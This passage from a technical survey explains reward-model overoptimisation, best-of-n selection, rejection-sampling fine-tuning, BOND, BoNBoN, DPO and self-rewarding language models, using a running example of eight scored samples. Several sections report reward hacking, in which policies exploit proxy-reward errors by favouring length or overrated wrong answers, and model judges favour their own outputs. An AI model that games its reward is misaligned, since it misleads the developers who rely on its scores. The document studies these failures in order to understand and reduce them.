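The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and held when tested up to n = 60,000, which is good evidence that it captures a real pattern and doesn't just fit the original data.

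True quality peaks where the derivative is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The best-of-n curve falls back to the initial policy's quality at twice the peak distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Because that divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, quality can decline slowly as n increases. If quality peaked at n = 100, it would take about 5 million samples to lose the whole gain. Quality falls much faster in the running example because there are only eight possible outputs and the highest-scoring one is wrong.

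The value of n at which quality peaks varies between systems. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before quality fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, but their quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues give two explanations for the gap between the proxy score and the gold score. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, selection partly favors answers whose noise happens to be high. When the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed, the gold score gains only the fraction Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)) of the proxy's gain, but it never declines. A more serious error must cause the decline, such as a proxy trained on ordinary answers scoring unusual ones incorrectly. For instance,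 if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers after extra length has stopped helping.

The gold model is also imperfect. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 samples by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Scoring the tornado below the sponge seems sensible, but the best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The experiment measures how far the proxy model diverges from the gold model, but not how far the gold model diverges from what people want.

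### The same failure in training

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen this failure with human judges. They trained a series of policies against an early reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse. Eventually, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Their later reward models still favoured longer summaries. When a human editor had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger model ranked the edited version higher less than 70% of the time, compared with 76% for people. Gao and colleagues likewise report that, in other experiments, optimised policies wrote very long answers even when short ones would have been better.

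Gao and colleagues found that, for a given KL divergence, training with PPO gained less than best-of-n selection and also overoptimised less. Part of that divergence can come from changes unrelated to the reward, so equal KL doesn't mean equal optimisation pressure. At the same proxy score, the two methods' results were much more alike, and PPO reached a slightly higher peak in gold score. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't raise the gold score at any given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

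Overoptimization also occurs without an explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same reinforcement-learning curve fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, when GPT-4 judges quality. A curve quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence that quality rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

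Collecting fresh human comparisons during training should help, because the reward model is then trained on the policy's current outputs. If the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up, splitting training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the gold score. This result extrapolates from the fitted curve and can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds.

### Selecting less greedily

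Can a better selection rule use more samples without this decline? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse the problem for a reward model whose root-mean-square error on the policy's own outputs is ε. They compare best-of-n with a better policy π*. The coverage C is the average of π*(y)/π(y) over outputs from π*, and is large when the original model rarely produces what the better policy would. For rewards between 0 and 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the amount by which best-of-n falls short of π* is at most

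$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

The first term shrinks because a larger group is more likely to contain a good output. The second grows because selection can make an output up to n times as likely, which magnifies any error in its score. An error on a rare output contributes little to ε but can dominate the result once n is large enough for the group to include that output.

The best n is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), which leaves a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3). For an error ε of 0.01, this shortfall is about 0.046, ignoring constant factors. Huang and colleagues prove that the best achievable shortfall is proportional to ε. These are worst-case results. If the better policy makes each output at most moderately more likely than before, best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes close to the optimum. In practice the right n is hard to find, because it depends on the unknown error and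 may differ between prompts.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of samples from the strength of selection. It aims to draw each output with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where β controls how cautious the rule is and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the policy that maximises the average score minus β times the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in an output's probability more heavily than KL does. The software estimates λ from one set of samples, then goes through a second set and accepts each sample with a probability proportional to its factor. As n grows with β fixed, the selected output approaches this distribution and not the top score.

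For the eight equally likely outputs of the running example, β = 0.1 gives λ = 0.55. Only samples 1, 5, 6 and 2 score above that, and the rule picks them with probabilities of 0.44, 0.31, 0.19 and 0.06. The overrated sample 1 is still the most likely choice, but the chance of a correct answer is 50%, higher than ordinary best-of-n reaches at any n. That chance depends heavily on β, and falls to 19% at β = 0.02.

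Soft best-of-n, a simpler variant, picks one of the n samples at random with probability proportional to exp(r/τ). A small τ gives nearly the same result as ordinary best-of-n, and a large τ makes the choice nearly uniform. With τ = 0.2, the eight samples above give a correct answer 43% of the time. As n grows, the rule approaches the KL-regularised policy that RLHF aims for. Huang and colleagues note that this policy can fail to achieve the best guarantee however one sets its parameter, because the weight on an output grows exponentially with its score, so an overrated output can still receive most of the probability.

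In the paper's experiments on GSM8K with a general-purpose reward model, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism rose and then stayed essentially level. But caution lowers accuracy when the reward model is right. If sample 1 had been correct, ordinary best-of-n would have picked a correct answer from these eight samples every time, while the cautious rule with β = 0.1 would have done so only 94% of the time.

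## Training on the winning samples, 2017 to 2026

A developer can sample and score outputs during training and teach the model to produce the winners on its first attempt, which avoids drawing n samples for every answer. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes fine-tuning as doing the inference computation during training instead of for every input.

### From board games to language models

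The idea came from game-playing programs. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), Anthony, Tian and Barber trained a neural network to play the board game Hex. The network could propose a move immediately, but a tree search that used the network to explore continuations found better moves. They trained the network to imitate the search, ran the search again with the improved network, and repeated the cycle, which they called expert iteration. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, also from 2017, learned Go in a similar way. Its network learned to predict both the winner of each game and the moves its search selected.

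The cycle improves the network only while the search plays better than the network alone. For language models, sampling several outputs and selecting among them replaces the search.

STaR (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022) applied the cycle to written reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each training question, and the software keeps the text if the answer is correct. Otherwise, it gives the model the correct answer and prompts it for reasoning that leads there. The developers then fine-tune the model on the texts they kept, and repeat. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) note in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that STaR takes a single greedy answer per question and that each round restarts from the original pretrained model. In the running example, if the greedy answer were 42, the software would discard it and prompt the model for an explanation that ends in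 36. A model that has been given the answer may write reasoning that reaches it without supporting it.

Several methods from 2023 draw more than one sample. RAFT, or reward-ranked fine-tuning (Dong and colleagues), draws n samples per prompt, fine-tunes the current policy on those with the highest reward, and repeats. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) summarises two related methods. ReST alternates between sampling from the current policy and improving it on those samples with offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed batch of data. ReST-EM repeats a simpler loop of sampling, filtering by a pass-or-fail check, and fine-tuning. Developers usually call the basic procedure rejection sampling or rejection-sampling fine-tuning. As Gui and colleagues describe, Meta used it to train its Llama 2 chat models on best-of-n samples in repeated rounds.

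The scorer determines which of the eight samples the policy trains on. Filtering with the verifier keeps samples 5, 6 and 7, which all answer 36, while keeping only the sample with the highest reward-model score selects sample 1, which answers 42.

The rule for choosing winners also affects which prompts the model learns from. In the *Rejection Sampling* chapter of his textbook, Lambert compares keeping the best output for each prompt with keeping the highest-scoring outputs overall. In his example of five prompts with four outputs each, the five highest-scoring outputs include two for one prompt and none for another. He also suggests fine-tuning a second model on randomly chosen outputs as a control. If the model trained on the winners does no better, the scores aren't providing a useful signal.

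### A policy gradient without penalties

Fine-tuning on verified samples looks like ordinary imitation, but it is also a form of REINFORCE. With a reward of 1 for correct samples, 0 for wrong ones and no baseline, the gradient estimate for the running example is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} r_i\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i \mid x) = \frac{1}{8}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_5 \mid x) + \nabla\log\pi(y_6 \mid x) + \nabla\log\pi(y_7 \mid x)\big]$$

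Supervised fine-tuning on samples 5 to 7 moves the weights in the same direction. The five wrong samples contribute nothing.

Subtracting a baseline turns the zeros into penalties. This makes the update less noisy but doesn't change its average. For the policy with a single weight, the filter needs about three times as many samples as leave-one-out to reach the same precision. This argument holds only while the samples come from the current policy. If training makes many passes over an old batch, the model increasingly copies those texts.

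Some implementations average over the correct samples instead of over the whole group, and skip the prompt if there are none. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) analyses this version. If p is the probability that a sample is correct, the average update is

$$\big(1 - (1-p)^G\big)\,\nabla\log p = \frac{1 - (1-p)^G}{p}\,\nabla p$$

The factor 1 − (1 − p)^G is the chance that the group contains at least one correct sample, and the gradients of correct samples average to ∇log p. Ordinary REINFORCE follows ∇p. With groups of eight, averaging makes the update 2.6 times as large as REINFORCE's when p is 0.375 and 6.7 times as large when p is 0.05, so difficult questions count for more. With very large groups, training maximises log p, and the paper notes that it is unclear whether the logarithm can be rigorously justified in reinforcement learning.

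The logarithm does give the method a guarantee, through a connection to the expectation-maximisation algorithm that *BRiTE* (2025) draws for this whole family of methods. Let q be the old policy's distribution over correct outputs. By Jensen's inequality,

$$\log \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} q(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(y)}$$

and the two sides are equal for the old policy. Fine-tuning on the correct samples raises the right-hand side. So a round that maximised it exactly, with unlimited samples, could not lower the average log-probability of success on the training questions. The guarantee doesn't extend to new questions or to the small samples that developers actually use.

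### Comparisons with methods that penalise failures

If penalties only reduce noise, a filter with enough fresh samples should do nearly as well as methods that penalize wrong samples. Xiong and colleagues tested this on about 860,000 mathematics problems, drawing four samples per prompt from the current policy at each iteration. They compared RAFT with several methods that also learn from wrong samples, including GRPO, which compares each sample's reward with its group's average. They also built RAFT++, which corrects for slightly outdated samples by weighting each token by the ratio of its current to its old probability. It stops reinforcing a token once that ratio exceeds a limit. The table shows average percentage accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks.

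| Method | Uses wrong samples | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | no | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE, rewards of +1 and −1 | yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

In two comparisons, RAFT++ comes within 0.2 and 0.8 points of GRPO, and the results have no error bars. On the Qwen model, correcting for old samples added 3.8 points, much more than the remaining gap to GRPO.

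The two methods differ more clearly in their training curves. RAFT++ improved faster at first, slowed down after about 100 iterations, and eventually fell behind GRPO. Its policy's entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability, also fell much faster. Xiong and colleagues conclude that training only on correct samples leaves the model with too little variety to find new solutions. In a further test on the Llama model, they raised the limit on each token's probability increase from 20% to 28%, which kept entropy higher and improved the later results. This supports their explanation, though the change also affects the updates directly.

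Wrong samples could even do harm, because REINFORCE with a reward of −1 for failure penalises every sample in a group where all are wrong, without giving the model anything better to imitate. Dropping those groups produced the largest improvement in the tests on the Llama model, and Xiong and colleagues argue that GRPO outperforms REINFORCE mostly because it ignores them. But subtracting the group's average reward also gives every sample in such a group an advantage of zero, and in their tests this change alone did not improve the reward, which fits their explanation poorly.

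Chaudhry found a much larger gap when he trained Qwen3-4B-Base on small sets of synthetic counting problems. For the filter, he drew 192 samples per problem from the original model once and fine-tuned on the correct ones. On the 73 problems that the original model solved only some of the time, this gave a test accuracy of 66.9%, about the same as the 67.3% before training, while GRPO reached 77.8%. The gap was 8 to 9 points on two other problem sets where both methods drew the same number of samples. Chaudhry tuned the filter's settings but not GRPO's, so poor tuning of the filter is unlikely to explain the gap.

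The most obvious difference from Xiong and colleagues' experiment is the age of the samples. When Chaudhry ran the filter for three rounds, sampling from the latest policy each time, accuracy rose to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap. That gain is only suggestive, since re-evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. GRPO drew new samples 300 times and used a higher learning rate and more samples than the three-round filter, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining gap comes from penalising failures.

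The model trained on Chaudhry's filtered samples also learned mostly from easy problems. In the set split evenly among three difficulty levels, hard problems supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct samples. Most of GRPO's gain came from hard test problems, so limiting the number of samples per problem might have narrowed the gap. Together, the two experiments suggest that filtering can compete with GRPO when the samples are fresh and the problems plentiful, but is a poor substitute when developers sample once from a weak model.

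### Training a model to match best-of-n

With a verifier, the winners of a group are the outputs that pass. With a reward model, developers also have to decide how far to push the policy towards high scores. The best-of-n distribution π_n, the distribution of the highest-scoring output among n samples, provides a definite target. It multiplies the original model's probability of each output by nearly nuⁿ⁻¹, where u is the quantile of the output's score among the original model's outputs. A policy that matched π_n would give best-of-n quality from one sample. The simplest approach is to fine-tune on the winners, which should reach the target with unlimited data. In practice, Gui and colleagues got only a marginal improvement this way, because the method uses one sample from each group and discards the rest.

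Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, a method from Google DeepMind, treat the task as making two distributions match. KL divergence is asymmetric, so there are two ways to measure the mismatch. The forward divergence averages over the target's outputs:

$$D_{KL}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_n}\left[\log\frac{\pi_n(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Minimising the forward divergence, D_KL(π_n‖π), where π is the policy and π_n is the best-of-n target, is the same as fine-tuning on best-of-n winners. This divergence becomes very large if the policy almost never produces something that the target often does, so minimising it pushes the policy to cover everything in the target, sometimes too broadly. The backward divergence, D_KL(π‖π_n), averages over the policy's own outputs and becomes very large if the policy produces things that the target almost never would. The policy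 can keep it fairly low by concentrating on one part of the target, which can make its outputs less varied.

Substituting the formula for the target shows that minimising the backward divergence is a familiar problem:

$$-D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_n) = (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log u(y)\big] - D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) + \log n$$

This is the usual RLHF objective with log u as the reward and a KL penalty coefficient of 1/(n − 1), or 1/7 for best-of-8. Only the ranking of outputs matters, so rescaling the reward model's scores doesn't change the objective. The logarithm gives more reward for improving bad outputs, so moving from the 10th to the 20th percentile gains as much as moving from the 50th to the top.

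BOND minimises a weighted average of the two divergences, called the Jeffreys divergence. On a summarisation task with n = 8, equal weights reduced both divergences. They also raised the policy's outputs in the reward ranking about as much as the backward divergence alone did, and more than the forward divergence alone.

### Why repeated rounds act like a larger n

A large n requires many samples for each winner and makes the target sensitive to small errors in u. BOND avoids both problems by using a small n and moving the anchor, the policy whose best-of-n distribution is the training target. With n = 2, once the policy has learned to match the anchor's best-of-2 distribution, it becomes the new anchor, and the next target is the best of two samples from it.

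The better of two samples from the original model ranks at or below quantile u with probability u². For the better of two such winners, the probability is (u²)² = u⁴, the same as for best-of-4. In general, M perfect rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to a single round of best-of-n^M:

$$\big(\cdots(u^{n})^{n}\cdots\big)^{n} = u^{\,n^M}$$

Ten rounds of best-of-2 therefore correspond to best-of-1,024, as in a knockout tournament. If the eight samples of the running example are compared in pairs, samples 1, 3, 5 and 7 win the first round, 1 and 5 win the second, and sample 1 wins the third, as it would in a direct choice among all eight. In training, the model's weights already reflect the earlier rounds, so each new round needs only two anchor samples per prompt.

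The practical version, J-BOND, draws those two anchor samples and one sample from the policy. It fine-tunes the policy on the better anchor sample, and gives the policy's own sample a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor samples and 0 otherwise. A median output scores below both a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is −(log 16)/4 = log 0.5, which equals log u at the median. At each step, the anchor's weights move a small fraction of the way toward the policy's, 2% in the main experiments.

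On Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND reached a higher reward for a given KL divergence than REINFORCE did at any of four penalty strengths. Google also used J-BOND to train the released Gemma 1.1 models. Both methods were optimising the same reward used to compare them, so a high value doesn't show that people would prefer the answers.

### Three other ways to match the target

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) uses only the backward divergence and a fixed n. It estimates u in advance by scoring samples from the original model, then optimises with PPO. About 200 samples per prompt were enough for the estimate. Increasing n takes no extra compute, because it only changes the weight on log u.

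They trained a small model to write positive film reviews, using several methods at several strengths. They then selected the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL divergence, meaning that no other model did better on both. Half of these came from variational best-of-n, 33% from ordinary PPO, 10% from DPO (direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference pairs) and 7% from BoNBoN. When they measured win rate instead of average reward, variational best-of-n again supplied half, but DPO rose to 42% and PPO fell to 4%. Best-of-n sampling itself did better than every trained model.

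BoNBoN, by Gui and colleagues, learns from both the best and the worst sample in each group. One part of its loss is ordinary fine-tuning on the best sample, y_b. The other compares it with the worst, y_w:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_b \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{ref}(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - (n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k}\right)^2$$

The last term is the average amount by which best-of-n raises the log-probability of the best sample relative to the worst. For n = 8 it is 18.15, which corresponds to multiplying the ratio of their probabilities by about 76 million. Because n determines this value, developers don't need to tune the strength of the comparison. Training on the comparison alone can lower the probability of both samples, as long as the worst one's falls further, and Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long answers.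 Also fine-tuning on the best sample prevents this.

In the BoNBoN paper's experiments on dialogue and summarisation, BoNBoN had the best trade-off between win rate and KL divergence among the trained models. Other methods that used pairs could match its win rate only by moving further from the original model, in some cases nearly doubling the average answer length. The experiments used the same reward model to rank the training samples and to measure win rates, so they mainly test how well each method imitates best-of-n. The results also conflict with those of Amini and colleagues, in which BoNBoN did poorly, especially at higher temperatures. Each group found its own method best, so the ranking of these methods remains unsettled.

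In the running example, BoNBoN would learn from samples 1 and 8. Both are wrong, and the three correct samples would have no effect.

In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) prove that repeated best-of-n converges to the equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to produce the higher-scoring output. If each round also mixes in some of the original model, the equilibrium includes a KL penalty. Their method, WIND (short for "win rate dominance"), searches directly for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other, with an optional KL penalty. When the penalty is small, this policy is provably close to the limit of repeated best-of-n. Yang and colleagues report results that match or exceed J-BOND's with less sampling and less training compute.

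### Lost variety and copied errors

Without a KL penalty or some other restraint, repeated best-of-n eventually puts all the probability on the outputs the reward model ranks highest. If the policy in the running example could produce only the eight outputs, its accuracy would fall to 1.4% after five perfect rounds of best-of-2, because it would almost always produce the overrated sample 1. Drawing fresh samples each round doesn't help, because the reward model overrates the same answer every time. Developers would have to stop early or retrain the reward model on the policy's new outputs.

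A perfect verifier avoids this problem and in principle leaves the relative probabilities of the correct outputs unchanged, but small samples still reduce variety. Suppose that correct solutions to the question use two methods equally often. Three correct samples will all use the same method 25% of the time, and a model that copied them exactly would lose the other method permanently. Even when all eight samples are correct, a filter reinforces them at the expense of correct solutions that weren't sampled. These changes cancel on average but accumulate as a random walk, the problem that Williams described for rewards that are always positive. GRPO makes no update when all the samples are correct, which may be partly why its entropy fell more slowly in Xiong and colleagues' experiments.

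But penalties don't fully solve the problem. In Chaudhry's experiment, the original model solved 98.0% of 100 test problems within 64 attempts, while the models trained with GRPO solved between 95.7% and 96.7%. The difference is within the margin of error, but neither GRPO nor the filter increased the number of problems the model could solve at all.

Checking only the final answer also lets bad reasoning through. If sample 7 reached 36 through two mistakes that cancelled out, fine-tuning would teach the model both mistakes and make them more likely in the next round's samples. Stricter checks can catch some of these cases. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026), which trains a system to recommend items, scores each piece of reasoning by how much it helps a fixed model predict the correct item. It rejects reasoning that does no better than predicting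 directly from the user's history. Reasoning that improves the prediction can still contain wrong steps.

Another precaution is to restart each round from an earlier model, as STaR does. This keeps errors from building up in the weights, though they can still pass from one round to the next through the training texts. Accuracy did not decline over Chaudhry's three rounds without restarts, but three rounds on 73 problems are too few to rule out slow damage.

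### Rejection sampling in recent training recipes

By 2026, rejection sampling had become a standard step alongside reinforcement learning. Lambert calls it one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference fine-tuning. It has no standard implementation, and developers may apply it after instruction tuning or after reinforcement learning. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes it as a bridge between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for programming models.

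*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for physical-world agents, places training on selected samples between two stages of reinforcement learning, an approach it credits to DeepSeek. The developers use the model from the first stage to generate four reasoning texts per question. A second language model rejects texts that are incoherent, repetitive or poorly grounded in the image, and the developers favour questions on which the remaining texts agree. They then return to the pretrained checkpoint, train it on the filtered data, and start the second stage from the resulting model. They do this because reinforcement learning improves reasoning but is an expensive way to extend it to many more questions. Favouring agreement is a limited safeguard against errors, because samples from one model can share the same mistake.

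Discarding failures is more wasteful for agents, because each attempt at a task consists of many actions, and a failed attempt may still contain many good ones. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a language model to judge each step, so that training can include the good steps of a failed attempt and leave out the bad ones. According to *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), other developers have a stronger model correct the failed attempts and then train on the corrected versions. That paper also cites evidence that models learn more from near misses than from random failures.

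## Training on chosen and rejected pairs, from 2023

Filtering discards failed samples, though comparing them with better ones could teach the model what to avoid. A preference pair includes both, with one output marked as chosen and another for the same prompt marked as rejected. Training makes the chosen output more likely relative to the rejected one. Developers need only a judgement of which output is better, and they can collect all the judgements before training starts.

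### From comparisons to a loss

Stiennon and colleagues fit their reward model using the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In this model, the probability that the winner y_w beats the loser y_l is σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

RLHF normally fits the reward r to human comparisons and then runs reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to merge the two stages into one. They started from the policy that maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence:

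$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one, and computing it would require a sum over all possible outputs. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the policy being trained in place of π* gives the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which training minimises on average over the pairs:

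$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The quantity r̂(y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) now plays the part of the reward, so DPO needs no separate reward model. The weights move in the direction

$$-\nabla L = \beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

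The bracket pushes the log-probability of the chosen output up and that of the rejected output down. The factor σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) sets how hard. It is 0.5 at the start, when the policy equals the reference model, rises towards 1 if the policy moves the wrong way on a pair, and falls towards 0 once the policy has clearly learned it. With β = 0.1, the chosen output has to gain on the rejected one by a factor of about 22,000 before the factor drops to 0.27. When Rafailov and colleagues left the factor out, the model could degenerate. With it, DPO did at least as well as PPO in their tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. (GRPO makes a similar update when the group has only two samples.)

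A pair records which output was preferred but not by how much. In the running example, sample 1 scores 0.8 points higher than sample 8, so the Bradley–Terry model gives it a 69% chance of being preferred. If labellers preferred sample 1 at that rate, DPO with β = 0.1 would stop once the ratio of sample 1's probability to sample 8's had grown by a factor of about 3,000. If the developer always marks sample 1 as chosen, the loss keeps falling as the ratio grows, so training has no natural stopping point.

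### When both probabilities fall

DPO's loss depends only on a difference between the two outputs in a pair, so training can lower the probability of both. BoNBoN's comparison term can do the same when used alone. The effect is common, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers on DPO's tendency to drive both probabilities towards zero. According to *DPO-Shift* (2025), the effect also appears on held-out test data.

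The lost probability can go to answers that mean the opposite of the chosen one. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained the small model OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

Razin and colleagues explain the effect geometrically. A language model scores each candidate token by comparing the token's vector with a vector that represents the text so far. Training on the pair moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens are similar, most of what their vectors share cancels out, and the remaining direction may be mostly unrelated to the chosen token or even point towards its opposite. For longer outputs, they derive a similarity score from the model's internal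 representations, and pairs with high scores contributed most to the effect.

In one experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose chosen and rejected responses were most similar prevented this drop, and worked better than adding a fine-tuning term to the loss.

Apart from similarity, an output that usually wins can also lose probability because the policy already overstates how often it wins. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a small DPO step raises an output's likelihood if the output wins more often than the current policy implies, and lowers it otherwise.

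### Which two samples make the pair

A group of eight contains 28 possible pairs. The table shows what several rules would select in the running example.

| Rule | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst, by reward model | Sample 1 (42) | Sample 8 (12) |
| Best against a random other, by reward model | Sample 1 (42) | 36 with probability 3/7, another 42 with 3/7, 12 with 1/7 |
| Correct against wrong, by verifier | One of samples 5 to 7 (36) | 42 with probability 4/5, 12 with 1/5 |

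Pairing the best sample with the worst selects the same two wrong answers as BoNBoN, and training on that pair makes 42 more likely relative to 12. Pairing the best sample with a random one does more damage, because three times in seven it rejects the correct answer, 36, in favour of 42. Using all the pairs would be safer here. Twelve of them set a 36 against a 42, and the reward model ranks the 36 higher in seven of those, even though it overrates sample 1.

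The case for pairing the best sample with the worst is that a scorer is less likely to rank them in the wrong order. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) tested this in *West-of-N* (a contraction of "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N") while training reward models, not policies. They drew n samples from the policy, used an existing preference model to find the best and worst, and added the pair to the training data for a new reward model.

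They also prove that if the preference model's predicted probabilities are never off by more than ε, the best sample truly beats the worst with probability at least 1 − 2ε as n grows without limit. With enough samples, the group will contain a pair whose true order is certain. The preference model gives that pair a probability of at least 1 − ε, so it gives its highest-ranked pair at least as much. The true probability for the highest-ranked pair can be at most ε lower, which makes it at least 1 − 2ε. But the bound on the error has to hold for every pair. In the running example, the reward model gives sample 1, which answers 42, a 52.5% chance of beating sample 5, which answers 36. If 36 should always beat 42, then ε is at least 0.525, so 1 − 2ε is negative and the result guarantees nothing.

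Setting n = 2 made the reward model worse, because the preference model had to label every pair, including the close ones. Larger values of n helped, up to 64, the largest tested, and the labels agreed more often with GPT-4's. The added pairs raised accuracy on human comparisons by up to about 2.3%, while doubling the human data raised it by roughly 1%. Dropping the pairs with the least certain labels helped further. Pace and colleagues looked for signs that sampling large groups exploited the preference model's errors and found none up to n = 64, though Gao and colleagues had seen overoptimisation begin at larger values in some settings.

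Part of the gain came from using pairs of the policy's own outputs, since the human comparisons mostly covered text that the policy would rarely write. Pace and colleagues repeated the procedure after reinforcement learning, with fresh samples from the new policy. The accuracy gain on the old human comparisons shrank, but the reward model got better at picking good outputs from the policy's own samples.

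### Pairs from a model that judges itself

Developers can also remake the pairs each round when training a policy with DPO, which is called iterative DPO. They sample from the current policy, score the samples, train on the new pairs and repeat. The scorer can be a reward model, or a fact-checking method if the pairs are meant to favour factual answers. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used the policy itself as the scorer.

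"Self-Rewarding Language Models" describes fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. The resulting model, M1, wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times, giving up to five points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades became the chosen and rejected answers in a pair. If their grades were equal, the prompt was dropped. Training M1 on 3,964 of these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO) produced M2, and training M2 the same way on 6,942 pairs of its own answers produced M3.

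With GPT-4 as the judge, M2 beat M1 on 55.5% of test prompts and lost on 11.7%. M3 beat M2 on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark rose from 9.9% for M1 to 20.4% for M3. Fine-tuning on only the good answers did not help, which is evidence that the rejected answers mattered.

More surprisingly, Yuan and colleagues claimed that the model also became a better judge. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 65.1% to 78.7% after training on the grading examples, then to 81.7% over the two rounds of DPO. Most of the improvement therefore came from human data, because they had selected the grading examples for agreement with human rankings. The average answer also more than doubled in length between M1 and M3, and judges tend to favour long answers. The researchers' own blind comparison supported the GPT-4 results, but it covered only 50 prompts.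 The model improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning.

Later work has dealt mainly with the judge. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that the earlier self-rewarding methods do poorly on mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps of a solution instead. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) lists known biases of model judges, including favouring longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own answers. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) reports that this last bias, self-preference, persists when the judge isn't told who wrote each answer. It edits the judge's internal activations to correct this, which reversed up to 97% of the unjustified verdicts in its test set.

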